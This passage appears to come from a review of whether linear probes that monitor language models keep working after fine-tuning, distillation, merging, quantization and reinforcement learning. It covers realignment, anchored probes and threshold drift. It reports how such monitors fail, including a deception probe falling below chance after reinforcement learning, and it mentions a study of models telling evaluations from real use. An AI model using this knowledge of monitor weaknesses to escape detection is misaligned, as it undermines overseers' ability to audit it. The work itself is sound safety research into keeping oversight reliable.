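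The results for reinforcement learning are less reassuring. One version of Olmo 3 7B received reinforcement learning on code directly after pretraining, without supervised fine-tuning. Over 2,400 steps, its accuracy at recalling one of ten assigned tasks fell from 59% to 51%, while refitted probes showed no trend. The model seems to have kept the information but used it less well. However, the same paper reports a comparison under a coding reward in which the accuracy of refitted probes fell from 86.4% to 79.2%, and that of a frozen probe fell about twice as much.

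Ravulapalli and Chadha don't reconcile these two results. With only a handful of checkpoints, a modest decline could easily produce no detectable trend, so the fall to 79.2% is still some evidence of a decline. But each result comes from a single training run, and the paper's public release lacks the trial data behind the stage-by-stage and reinforcement-learning comparisons. Reinforcement learning may well reduce what a linear probe can detect, but the evidence is weak.

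### Where in the prompt the probe reads

Post-training can affect some positions in a prompt much more than others. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, studied six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. Each prompt contained a German text and asked whether a human or an AI had written it. Laubrock fitted probes to the activations over the text and to those at the last position of the prompt, from which the model produces its answer.

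The measure is d′, which is the separation s from the worked example, calculated here from AUROC. A d′ of 0 means guessing.

Post-training changed little over the text. When Laubrock moved a probe between a base model and its post-trained version, in either direction, d′ fell by at most 0.15 on average at any depth. For newspaper articles and textbook summaries, many probes already had the highest d′ the number of texts allowed, so a small loss could have gone unnoticed. The short chat messages are a better test, and the largest loss on them was 0.16.

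This stability isn't very surprising. A classifier that only counted words separated human from AI texts as well as the probes did, which means much of the information is in the wording. Post-training doesn't change the words in the prompt, so a probe that relies on them would fail only if the activations over the text no longer encoded them.

Refitted probes did worse at the answer position after post-training in four of the six model families on at least one set of texts. On textbook summaries, d′ in the upper third of the layers fell by 0.90 for Gemma 3 4B and by 0.70 for the Think version of Olmo 3. A fall from 3.0 to 2.1, for example, would lower AUROC from 0.983 to 0.931. OLMo 2 showed no decline, and in Apertus d′ fell on the chats but rose on the newspaper articles.

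A plausible explanation for the difference between positions is that post-training changes what the model gathers at the answer position. Each position in a transformer can draw on earlier positions but not later ones, so the answer position has to gather whatever it needs from the text. Information that is still present at the text positions may then become harder to find at the end of the prompt, where many probes take their input.

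The choice of position may also explain why two studies disagree about how post-training affects truth probes. Wu and Wei found that it lowered probe error in Olmo 3. For statements on a range of facts, Laubrock found that d′ fell from 1.89 in the Olmo 3 7B base model to 1.64 in its Think version, equivalent to a rise in probe error from 0.09 to 0.12. Wu and Wei used prompts that contained only the statement and chose the layer for each probe. Laubrock put a question before the statement and an answer cue after it, and fixed the layer at two thirds of the network's depth. The 7B models also differed, since Wu and Wei tested the Instruct version. In Laubrock's six model families, d′ for these statements rose in three and fell in three.

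A refitted probe can also give almost the same result before and after post-training even when the model's behaviour changes greatly. Laubrock tested negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes at the answer position separated true from false statements perfectly in every base model, and perfectly or nearly so after post-training. But in its own answers, the Apertus base model tended to rate the false statements as more likely to be true (d′ = −0.88). After supervised fine-tuning, it ranked every true-false pair correctly.

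To locate the change, Laubrock copied activations from the fine-tuned models into the base models. In OLMo 2, copying only the activations over the statement at layer 12 produced 82% of the improvement in the answers. In Apertus, copying the activations over the statement produced at most 23% at any layer, and most of the improvement came from the positions after the statement. Post-training often doesn't change the activations at the text positions, but an auditor can't assume that it never does.

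### The training data

The clearest evidence linking pretraining data to linear readability comes from counting how often facts appear in that data. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied about two dozen relations, such as the one between a country and its largest city. For each relation, they looked for a single linear map that turns the model's representation of any subject into its representation of the matching object. In one example, the subject is Miles Davis and the object is the trumpet. They tested each map by using it to edit the subject's representation and checking whether the model's answer changed as intended, such as from trumpet to guitar.

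The success rate of these edits correlated strongly (r = 0.82) with how often the subject and object appeared together in the training text. On average, edits worked more than 90% of the time once a pair had appeared together about 1,000 times for OLMo 7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J (6B) and 4,000 times for OLMo 1B. It made no difference whether the pair reached that count early or late in pretraining.

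A model can be good at a task even when a linear tool gives auditors a poor account of how it does it. OLMo 7B, given a few examples, named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but edits based on the linear map worked only 44% of the time. This kind of mismatch seems more likely for subjects that are rare in the training text, where these stars and their constellations had appeared together only about 21 times on average.

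These results are correlational, because Merullo and colleagues did not train models on altered data. Common relations may differ from rare ones in ways other than frequency. Merullo and colleagues also measured the quality of a linear map, which is a stricter test than whether a probe can classify a property. The data could plausibly have such an effect, since Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, found that a tiny transformer develops a linear direction for truth when true statements tend to appear together in its training data.

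Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, studied whether filtering toxic text out of pretraining data, as developers commonly do, makes toxicity harder to control later. They pretrained models with the 1-billion-parameter OLMo design on a filtered web corpus, varying the share of added text from the forum 4chan between 0% and 25% of the total. They then fitted a linear probe for toxicity to each attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention component).

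The probes were about one percentage point more accurate, on average, in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the model trained with none, and more of the heads reached high accuracy. This suggests that filtering a topic out of the training data can make that topic harder to detect inside the model. However, Li and colleagues added the toxic text to a fixed amount of ordinary text, so the total grew from 20.1 billion to 25.7 billion tokens. Longer pretraining made information easier to read in Olmo 3 and Pythia, so the extra training may account for some of the improvement here.

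No published experiment seems to have varied only the pretraining mixture and then fitted new probes. Such an experiment would replace some of the text while keeping the number of tokens and the rest of the recipe the same, and would train several models on each mixture. Without it, nobody can say how much of the fall in error during Olmo 3's second stage came from the new mixture.

Researchers have isolated the effect of data better in fine-tuning. Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 7B base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations and 1,994 examples of judging whether a human or an AI had written a news article. Three versions used the same articles and differed only in the labels, which were correct, random, or based on a stereotype that AI writing is formal.

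The training labels had a large effect on the model's answers. On newspaper articles from a separate collection, d′ was 2.18 after training with correct labels and −0.06 after training with random ones. On chat messages, training with correct labels made the answers worse, and d′ fell to −0.58, because the features that mark AI writing in news don't mark it in chats. The performance of refitted probes at the answer position hardly changed. On the chats, where their d′ could have risen or fallen, it was 1.42 in the base model and between 1.32 and 1.45 after fine-tuning.

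This is good evidence that a small change in fine-tuning data can alter what a model does with information without making that information much harder to read. The result may not hold for full-scale post-training, because Laubrock trained only a small set of added weights on about 2% of the conversations that OLMo 2's developers used. Fine-tuning on the ordinary conversations alone also did not reproduce the changes in the official model's answers.

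*Pando* (2026) tested whether mixing general text into the fine-tuning data makes a model easier to read, as it might by keeping the model closer to its pretrained state. The models were fine-tuned on decisions about buying a car, with one part web text or instruction data to four parts task data. The paper measured the accuracy of auditing agents given different interpretability tools, not the accuracy of refitted probes. Mixing made no significant difference to agents using tools that read the model's internals. An agent using gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each input, scored 82.2% without mixing and 85.9% with either kind of added text, but each comparison used at most 60 models.

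## How fine-tuning, distillation and merging affect existing probes

After a developer updates a model, auditors can keep using an old probe if it still ranks examples correctly. Quantization rarely disturbs this ranking. Small fine-tuning runs damaged many probes in the largest benchmark, but in other studies probes still worked after much heavier training. Nobody seems to have tested whether existing probes work on models made by merging separately trained ones.

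### A benchmark of frozen probes

Duan trained probes on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and tested the same probes, unchanged, after twelve model updates. The probes monitored four properties: whether a prompt was harmful, whether it described a high-stakes situation, whether it contained personal information, and whether an alarming-sounding request from XSTest was actually unsafe. The probe for the last property is the refusal monitor, since a model should refuse the unsafe requests. Each probe read one of six layers at the final token of the prompt.

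Five of the updates were forms of quantization. The other seven used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap and popular way to fine-tune. LoRA leaves each original weight matrix W alone and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds to W:

W′ = W + BA.

The rank here was 16, so B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Duan trained three of these adapters for each model, one each for general instructions, refusals, and rewriting text to remove personal information. Duan also tested each adapter after merging it into the model's weights. The remaining update was QLoRA, which trains an adapter on top of a 4-bit quantized model.

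A "large drop" is a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05, and Duan treated a probe as unusable if its AUROC was below 0.70. The results cover 2,520 cells, each a combination of model, property, update, layer and random training sample.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Large drops | AUROC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization (five methods) | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006, by type | 1.9% | 0% |
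| LoRA, separate adapter | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, folded into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The contrast between quantization and fine-tuning holds for any cutoff from 0.03 to 0.07. Fewer than 7% of the quantization cells had a large drop, compared with more than 35% in every LoRA group. This is likely because engineers design quantization to preserve a model's outputs and use fine-tuning to change them.

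The exact percentages for fine-tuning are less reliable. All 1,680 fine-tuning cells come from only eight training runs, and many of these cells fail or survive together. When Duan repeated the refusal adapter training with three random seeds, the median drop varied by up to 0.024, more than half the typical drop of about 0.04. The higher rate for QLoRA may have little to do with quantization, because its adapter was trained only on refusals, while the LoRA figures average over three kinds of training.

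How often probes degraded depended heavily on the property they monitored. Across all twelve updates, AUROC dropped by at least 0.05 in 57% of cells for personal information, 36% for harmfulness, 21% for high stakes and 8% for refusal. Quantization caused only 16 of the 768 drops of this size, so the share after fine-tuning alone must be at least 82% for personal information and at most 12% for refusal.

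Part of this spread comes from the AUROC scale. The refusal probes started at a median AUROC of 0.993 and the personal-information probes at 0.848. If scores are normally distributed, losing a fifth of the separation between classes would lower AUROC by 0.018 for the refusal probes and 0.053 for the personal-information probes, so only the second would count as a large drop. But the personal-information probes did lose 40% to 50% of their separation in a later experiment, where their AUROC fell by 0.13 to 0.15.

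Duan suggests that personal information is a fine-grained property, which the model may represent along directions where its activations vary little, so a small shift does more harm. Another suggested cause, that some of the adapters directly retrained how the model handles such information, can't be the main one, because in the later experiment the fall was about as large after training on refusals.

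### Realigning a stale probe

The damaged probes failed mostly because the information had moved within the model, not because it was lost. Duan refitted probes in 42 cells and recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC.

Refitting takes labels, but realignment does not. The auditor runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and records both sets of activations. If the columns of X are the old activations and those of X′ are the new ones, the auditor looks for a matrix M that makes

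‖MX′ − X‖²

as small as possible. M translates new activations into approximations of the old ones, and the frozen probe then scores a new activation h′ as w·(Mh′) + b. If the update was a pure rotation, so that h′ = Rh, then M = Rᵀ undoes it exactly.

With fewer prompts than dimensions, many matrices fit perfectly but most work badly on new prompts, so the auditor has to restrict M. Shire and Kim tried two common restrictions: a ridge map, which penalizes large entries, and a Procrustes map, which allows only rotations and reflections.

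Since w·(Mh′) equals (Mᵀw)·h′, realigning the activations is the same as giving the probe new weights, Mᵀw. The repaired probe is still a linear probe on the new activations, so it can't do better than the best such probe. A successful repair is therefore further evidence that the information survived. The method requires the auditor to keep the old model, or at least its activations on a set of prompts.

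Duan tested realignment on 216 cells. The probe didn't need repair in 105 of them, and realignment repaired it in the other 111. A repair counted as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or raised AUROC above 0.70. This standard was lenient, but the typical repair far exceeded it. The best realigned probes reached 0.853 to 0.861 for personal information, against 0.855 before the update, and 0.954 to 0.958 for harmfulness, against 0.951. Maps fitted to shuffled pairs of activations made the probes much worse, so the repair depends on pairing activations from the same prompt.

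Realignment doesn't always work this well. Shire and Kim describe an anonymous study that applied frozen probes across the post-training stages of OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3-4B. Realignment closed much of the gap to a refitted probe, but the realigned probe sometimes still fell below the refitted one, and sometimes did worse than the unchanged probe. Even if a probe ranks examples correctly again, its old threshold may still give the wrong false-positive rate.

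### Distilled and instruction-tuned successors

Tsatsos asked whether a probe for harmful requests still works after the much larger changes between a base model and its successors. For each of four base models, the study tested the reasoning model that DeepSeek had distilled from it and the chat model that the base model's developer had released.

The probes were tested only on types of XSTest prompt that were absent from their training data. The table compares the original probe on the base model, the same probe frozen and applied to each successor, and a probe refitted to that successor. The angle is the rotation of the "safety direction", which runs from the average activation for safe prompts to the average for unsafe ones.

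| Base model | Original AUROC | Distilled: frozen / refitted | Angle | Instruction-tuned: frozen / refitted | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 / 0.881 | 35° | 0.872 / 0.899 | 34° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 / 0.930 | 35° | 0.925 / 0.948 | 24° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 / 0.923 | 31° | 0.926 / 0.951 | 17° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 / 0.958 | 31° | 0.938 / 0.948 | 17° |

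The frozen probes' AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, although the safety direction had rotated by 17° to 35°. In the worst case, Qwen2.5-Math-7B after distillation, the margin of error allows a loss of about 0.045. The agreement across four model families is stronger evidence than any single figure.

Refitted probes scored 0.006 to 0.033 AUROC higher than frozen ones on every successor, so some of the information moved. The frozen probes kept their old scores partly because harmful and harmless requests are easier to separate in the successors. An auditor who only checks whether AUROC has fallen would therefore miss what the probes lost.

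The rotation is probably real rather than sampling noise. Tsatsos corrected for noise by splitting the prompts into halves, and the cosines changed by no more than 0.03. The rotation also isn't specific to safety. Under distillation, 38 control directions, built from labels such as whether a prompt starts with "How", rotated by similar amounts.

As in the worked example, a rotation of θ should leave a frozen probe with cos θ of the new model's separation. For the distilled models this predicts 82% to 86%, but the frozen probes kept 88% to 98%. A fitted probe gives little weight to noisy directions, so a rotation into those directions reduces its separation less. Tsatsos offers this kind of explanation tentatively, because the pattern comes from four models and did not hold consistently for the instruction-tuned ones.

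### How much the surviving probes read

As with Laubrock's texts, a probe may still work after an update because it relies on little more than the wording. To check this, Tsatsos trained a classifier only on counts of short character sequences in the text. It reached an AUROC of 0.728 on XSTest, well below the original probes' 0.878 to 0.931, so the probes were clearly using more than the wording on that test.

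The probes did less well on OR-Bench, a separate collection of toxic prompts and harmless ones that sound dangerous. The original probes scored 0.669 to 0.840, against 0.640 for the text-only classifier. For Llama-3.1-8B the difference was only 0.03, within the margin of error. At their default threshold, the probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts.

Frozen probes also still worked on OR-Bench, where their AUROC changed by −0.015 to +0.053. But they respond partly to alarming language. A probe for something less visible in the wording, such as whether the model represents its answer as false, might not transfer as well.

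### Why the studies disagree

The amount of training can't explain why Tsatsos found so little damage and Duan so much. DeepSeek's distillation probably changed the models far more than a rank-16 adapter would, yet the frozen probes still worked. Probes have also kept working across many ordinary releases. In Shire and Kim's 18 comparisons, which covered 16 public model updates, the AUROC of a frozen probe for harmful prompts never changed by more than 0.0058.

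The choice of property explains part of the disagreement. The refusal monitor, which used XSTest like Tsatsos's main test, had a median loss of only 0.005. The benchmark's worst results were for personal information, which neither Tsatsos nor Shire and Kim tested. Such probes may also do worse on real releases. Shire and Kim cite a study of privacy filters for AI agents by Das and Fioretto, in which probes trained on Qwen2.5-7B became less accurate at most layers of its instruction-tuned version. However, accuracy also falls when scores merely shift past a threshold.

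The property can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary harmfulness probes often failed in the benchmark too. XSTest probes can also degrade. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on only 256 or 512 refusal examples. The AUROC of ordinary frozen probes on XSTest fell by 0.05 to 0.08 in the 7-billion-parameter model and by 0.08 to 0.10 in the 3-billion-parameter one. Duan used the same 7-billion-parameter model but different refusal data. Bakker and Louizos also report means where Duan reports medians, so a few badly damaged layers would affect Bakker and Louizos's figures more.

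Token position is a plausible cause. Tsatsos fed in raw text and averaged the activations over the last eight tokens, which are part of the request. Duan used the chat format and read only the final token, from which the model begins its answer. Laubrock found that post-training hardly affected probes over the text but weakened some at the answer position. Fine-tuning on refusals changes how the model starts its answers, so it might well rearrange the activations there without affecting those at earlier positions.

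Duan also tested probes that read the model's response. Across 12 cells, these lost 0.082 on average, while probes at the end of the prompt lost 0.030. The damage therefore isn't limited to the final prompt token. The result also fits the idea that probes lose more where the activations depend more on how the model answers. But the comparison doesn't include positions within the request, where that idea predicts the smallest loss.

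Choosing a good layer matters less than one might expect. Tsatsos picked a layer for each probe, while Duan averaged over six fixed layers, including some an auditor would never use. But when Tsatsos tested a simpler classifier at every layer, the largest loss at any layer was 0.030.

The breadth of the fine-tuning data may also matter. The released chat and reasoning models were trained on large, varied datasets, while most of the adapters were trained on one narrow behaviour. Narrow training could push a model toward the same response on many prompts and weaken distinctions that it would need to keep under broad training. No study has isolated this effect. A direct test would apply the same probes, at the same positions, to narrowly and broadly fine-tuned versions of one model.

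Until someone runs such a test, auditors can't infer from the size or type of an update whether a probe will still work, but they can decide which probes to check first. Duan trained a predictor on facts available before the new model is tested, such as the property being probed, the layer and how well the probe separated its training examples. For kinds of update left out of its training data, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual changes in AUROC, compared with 0.58 for simple averages over similar cases. For a model left out of the training data, the predictor was only slightly better than the averages (0.67 versus 0.64), which is unsurprising because the data covered only two models.

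### Anchored probes

Bakker and Louizos propose a probe that depends less on a particular model's coordinates. The auditor chooses a fixed set of example prompts, called anchors, and describes each new input by how far it lies from each anchor. Let g(x) be the activations for input x from all the layers, joined into one long vector. With anchors a₁ to a_k, the probe reads the list

[angle(g(x), g(a₁)), …, angle(g(x), g(a_k))].

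Every model yields a list of k angles, whatever its width or depth, so the same probe can in principle work on any model. The probe is an ordinary linear classifier on these angles.

Anchored probes lost less AUROC than ordinary ones after the refusal fine-tuning. Anchoring reduced the loss from 0.05–0.08 to 0.001–0.012 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and from 0.08–0.10 to 0.03–0.04 for the 3-billion-parameter model. In the tests after updates, g(x) combined six layers.

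It isn't clear that the anchors cause the improvement. On the larger model, a single-layer anchored probe did worse than the ordinary probe in most settings, by 0.13 in one of them. Much of the benefit may come from combining layers, which would let the probe rely on the layers that the update changed least. A fair comparison would give an ordinary probe the same six layers.

Bakker and Louizos found that the combined-layer probes did about as well or better with the anchors' original activations than with new ones from the updated model. In the 3-billion-parameter model after LoRA training on 512 examples, the loss was 0.036 with the original activations and 0.065 with new ones. These results also fit poorly with the geometric explanation that an update rotates all activations together. Such a rotation would preserve the angles between activations as long as the auditor ran the anchors through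 the updated model too, so using new anchor activations should have made the probes more stable.

Anchored probes are more clearly useful when a developer replaces a model with an unrelated one. Bakker and Louizos moved probes for trivia questions between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same width and number of layers. Ordinary probes did no better than chance, while anchored probes transferred strongly. This shows how much an ordinary frozen probe relies on the coordinates that a fine-tuned model inherits from its base model.

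Even anchored probes can fail without warning. One transferred probe, which predicted whether a model would solve a mathematics problem, had an AUROC of only 0.52 on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. A probe trained on that model reached 0.79, so the model's activations contained information that the transferred probe did not detect.

### Reinforcement learning

How much reinforcement learning affects frozen probes seems to depend on how much it changes the model. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos tested at least three checkpoints that other researchers had trained from the same base models by reinforcement learning alone. On the same prompts, their activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with those of the base model, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for the distilled models. AUROC changed by at most 0.002. Tsatsos points out that these checkpoints changed too little to test whether a probe survives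 change, so the result doesn't show how heavier reinforcement learning would affect probes.

The released checkpoints of OLMo 3 offer a better test. In the anonymous study that also tried realignment, most of the gap between frozen and refitted probes appeared after supervised fine-tuning, and preference tuning and reinforcement learning added less. Shire and Kim describe another anonymous study that trained probes on the base and post-trained checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B and Apertus 8B. When each probe was applied to the other checkpoints, it still ranked examples correctly, but its threshold drifted.

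Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for a direction in a model's activations that separates tests from ordinary use. They took 16 pairs of prompts, each presenting a task once as real use and once as an evaluation, and averaged the differences in activations. In OLMo 3, the directions after supervised fine-tuning, DPO and the final reasoning stage had cosine similarities of at least 0.998 with each other. Their similarity to the base model's direction was only 0.72 in the 7B model and 0.83 in the 32B model.

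Heidari and colleagues used the same prompts at every stage, so a change of prompts can't explain the low cosine with the base model. But they computed a new direction at each stage and did not test a frozen probe. A cosine of 0.83 is a rotation of 34°, and the probes for harmful requests still worked after a rotation of that size. The study is therefore better evidence that the direction changed little after supervised fine-tuning than that a probe from the base model would fail.

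Some reinforcement learning does more damage. In Ravulapalli and Chadha's run with a coding reward, a frozen probe lost about twice as much accuracy as a refitted one. *The Probe Went Silent* (bigsnarfdude, 2026), a blog post about work by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, describes a far larger failure. After reinforcement learning on coding, with no penalty from a detector, the AUROC of an "off-domain" deception probe fell from 0.991 to 0.376, which is worse than guessing. This is a second-hand account of one result, and it contrasts with *Honesty Is a Race*, where frozen probes kept an AUROC of at least 0.92 through ten runs. It is still a good reason to test probes after reinforcement learning as well as after supervised fine-tuning.

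### Folding in an adapter and combining models

"Merging" can mean two operations with very different risks. The first folds a LoRA adapter into its own base model. A server can keep the adapter separate and compute Wx + B(Ax) for each input x, or store the single matrix W + BA and compute (W + BA)x. The results are equal apart from rounding, so folding in the adapter should not affect a probe.

Duan confirmed that folding an adapter into the model's weights has little effect on probes. The median difference in AUROC change between separate and folded adapters was zero, and only three of 720 matched pairs had a large drop in one version but not the other. So when a probe fails after such a merge, the cause is the fine-tuning.

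Combining separately trained models is a real change. If θ₀ stands for the base model's weights and τᵢ for what fine-tuning on task i added to them, a simple merged model has the weights

θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂ + …,

where each α sets how much of a task's update to include. For one linear layer and one input, averaging the weights of two models also averages their outputs. A linear probe would then give the average of its two old scores, so a probe that worked on both parents should work on the merged layer.

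This reassurance doesn't extend to a whole network. *CrossMean* (2026) notes that each merged layer receives its input from earlier merged layers, not from either parent. Small differences can therefore build up with depth, and averaging the weights doesn't generally average the outputs of each layer's nonlinear parts. Separately trained models may also arrange their features differently. *Decom-Renorm-Merge* (Chaichana, Trachu et al., 2025) argues that fine-tuning can reach the same behaviour through different arrangements of weights, so the same entry in two weight matrices may no longer play the same role.

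Researchers have measured how far activations move under this kind of merging. *Representation Surgery for Multi-Task Model Merging* (2024) calls the difference "representation bias". *SE-Merging* (2025) defines it as the average distance between the final-layer activations of the merged model and those of the model fine-tuned for the task, on the same inputs:

d = (1/N) Σ ‖f_merged(x) − f_task(x)‖₁.

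In image models for tasks such as reading traffic signs and house numbers, *SurgeryV2* (2024) found that activations from the merged and original models often formed visibly different clusters. This bias was smaller with AdaMerging, which tunes how much of each model to include, than with plain averaging or simply summing the fine-tuning updates.

None of these studies tests a probe, and no other published work appears to have tested frozen probes on models merged from separately trained parents. Measuring representation bias isn't a good substitute for testing a probe, because a probe can still work after activations shift a lot, as happened in the distilled models.

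The task scores of merged models suggest that the risk to probes varies widely. Chaichana and colleagues merged five versions of Llama-3.1-8B, each fine-tuned for a different task with LoRA. Average accuracy fell from 90.5% for the separate models to 61.5% with plain averaging, and the best merging method reached only 74.3%. Such a large change in behaviour probably comes with large changes in the activations. Instella-MoE's developers averaged three variants trained on similar data, and the merged model outscored each of them. Probes seem much more likely to keep working after this kind of merge.

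Researchers who merge models already use interpretability tools, but not to check whether a model remains easy to audit. *Escaping Low-Dimensional Overlap* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains sparse autoencoders on the weight updates of different models to combine the updates with less interference, and judges the results by task scores. Testing auditability would take little extra work. Researchers could train a probe on the common base model, apply it unchanged to each parent and to the merged model, and then refit it on each. Comparing the results would separate the damage caused by merging from the damage caused earlier by fine-tuning.

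## How model updates affect a probe's false-alarm rate

After a model update, a frozen probe may still rank prompts correctly but produce far more false alarms at its old threshold. Shire and Kim measured how often this happens across 16 updates between public models with up to 9 billion parameters.

### How the test worked

Shire and Kim trained linear probes to detect harmful prompts from activations averaged over each prompt's tokens. They chose the layer using only the old model, and set the threshold so that at most 1% of a separate set of benign prompts reached it. They then scored the same test prompts again on the new model, using the same probe and threshold.

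A threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate depends on very few prompts. With 1,000 benign prompts, it is near the tenth-highest score, and a different sample would shift it. Shire and Kim therefore split the benign prompts at random 1,000 times, each time using one part to set the threshold and the other to test it. They averaged the results over these splits and over five versions of each probe.

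Phase 1 of the study covered six updates from a base model to its instruction-tuned version and one from Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base models. The test prompts came from Aegis 2.0, a publicly available safety dataset. Shire and Kim also tested two of these updates on another dataset, WildGuardMix, for a total of nine combinations of update and dataset. Phase 2 covered nine updates on WildGuardMix alone. Eight of them started from a model that already had some post-training, such as an older version of a chat model.

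### What happened at the old threshold

The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of the nine Phase 1 cells and two of the nine Phase 2 cells. In one Phase 2 cell it fell by more than half. The largest rise, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came with the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058.

The table shows eight of the cells.

| Update | Phase | False-positive rate, after ÷ before | Harmful prompts caught, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
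|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1 → Instruct | 1 | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B → Instruct | 1 | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B → Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B → Instruct | 1 | 1.6 | 37.1% → 42.7% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| OLMo 2 7B base → SFT | 2 | 5.9 | 71.0% → 89.8% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct → Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2 | 2.3 | 77.3% → 83.9% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
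| OLMo 2 7B SFT → DPO | 2 | 1.05 | 82.9% → 83.7% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 → v0.2 | 2 | 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

(The ratios are averages over the random splits, which is why Mistral's is 17.4 and not 15.)

Wherever the false-positive rate doubled, the probe also detected more harmful prompts, because scores rose for both harmful and benign prompts. The dangerous case is in the last row, where the probe detected half as many harmful prompts as before.

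Shire and Kim did not register these headline counts in advance, though they did register many other predictions. They set the two-fold cutoff after seeing the first Phase 1 scores. Three of the eight Phase 1 rises are between 2.1 and 2.4 and fall below 2 in some of the random splits, so the count of eight is somewhat uncertain. The Mistral result is more reliable because its ratio stayed above 10 in nearly all the splits.

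The effect of an update also depends on the target rate. With the threshold set for 5% false positives, the rate doubled in only five of the 18 cells. This is partly arithmetic. If scores are normally distributed and all rise by one standard deviation, a 1% rate goes up 9-fold but a 5% rate only 5-fold. But a looser threshold isn't necessarily safer. The same study also tested whether the rate missed its target by more than it had on the old model. By that measure, six of seven Aegis updates did damage at 5% and only two at 1%.

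### Why the two phases can't be compared

Shire and Kim changed both the kind of update and the way of reading the prompt between phases, so either could explain why thresholds were disturbed when base models became chat models but mostly not after later updates. In Phase 1, they gave every model the raw prompt, even the chat models. In Phase 2, they put prompts into each chat model's own format and averaged over the user's message only. They also chose the Phase 2 updates by a rule fixed in advance, which they had not done for Phase 1.

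How a probe reads the prompt clearly affects its false-positive rate after an update. When Shire and Kim repeated Phase 2 with probes on the last position of the formatted prompt, no update doubled the false-positive rate, and three updates cut it by more than half. The layer also changed in some of these tests, so position may not fully explain the difference.

A controlled experiment by Shire and Kim gives better evidence on how the kind of training matters. They fine-tuned the Mistral-7B base model with LoRA and read every version in the same raw format. After 25 steps on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, the false-positive rate was off target by a factor of about 1.6 on average across layers. After 25 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the factor was about 10. With both datasets, the error was greatest at 25 steps and smaller after longer training. Shire and Kim suggest that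 safety training moves benign prompts toward the side the probe treats as harmful. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

### The two-moment model

Shire and Kim found that two numbers account for most of the change in the false-positive rate: the mean and the standard deviation of the benign scores (their first two moments, roughly speaking). The calculation runs as follows:

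1. Score a set of benign prompts with the frozen probe on the old model, and compute the mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀.
2. Score the same prompts on the new model, giving μ₁ and σ₁.
3. Shift and stretch each old score x so that the whole set has the new mean and spread: x̃ = μ₁ + (x − μ₀)σ₁/σ₀.
4. Count the share of adjusted scores at or above the threshold T. That share is the modelled false-positive rate.

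Solving x̃ ≥ T for x shows that the update acts like a change of threshold on the old model, from T to

T′ = μ₀ + (T − μ₁)σ₀/σ₁.

Suppose the old benign scores are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the threshold T is 2.33. If an update raises the mean to 0.5 and the standard deviation to 1.2, then T′ = (2.33 − 0.5)/1.2 = 1.53, and the false-positive rate rises from 1% to 6.4%. The higher mean alone would have raised it to 3.4%, and the wider spread alone to 2.6%.

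The model calculates a set of prompts' false-positive rate from their new scores, so it explains the change rather than forecasting it. It could still have failed, for instance if updates had pushed a few benign prompts far above the rest. Before scoring Phase 2, Shire and Kim predicted that the model would come within a factor of 1.5 of the true change in at least 80% of 63 cells (nine updates at seven layers each). It did so in 90.5% of them.

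Many of those cells were easy to predict because their rates had hardly changed. In the 22 cells where the rate changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the model was close in 17, while a version that allowed only a shift in the average score was close in nine. An auditor who corrects only the average score will therefore often miss the target false-alarm rate, because changes in the spread of scores also affect it.

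### A check without labels

The estimated-rate check turns this idea into an alarm. It uses only the stored benign prompts that set the threshold, and treats their scores as normally distributed:

G = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)].

The numerator of G estimates the false-positive rate on the new model, and the denominator estimates the rate on the old one. The check raises an alarm if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5, so it would raise one in the example above, where G is 6.4. Shire and Kim evaluated the alarms on other benign prompts, so this test is fairer than the one for the two-moment model.

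They compared the check with several alternatives on 156 Phase 1 cells, this time including every second layer of each model. The false-positive rate had doubled or halved in about 103 of these cells, on average over the random splits.

| Check | Damaged cells flagged | Undamaged cells flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC falls by 0.05 or ends below 0.70 | 1.9% | 0% |
| Estimated-rate check | 91.8% | 10.2% |
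| Direct count of stored prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 11.4% |
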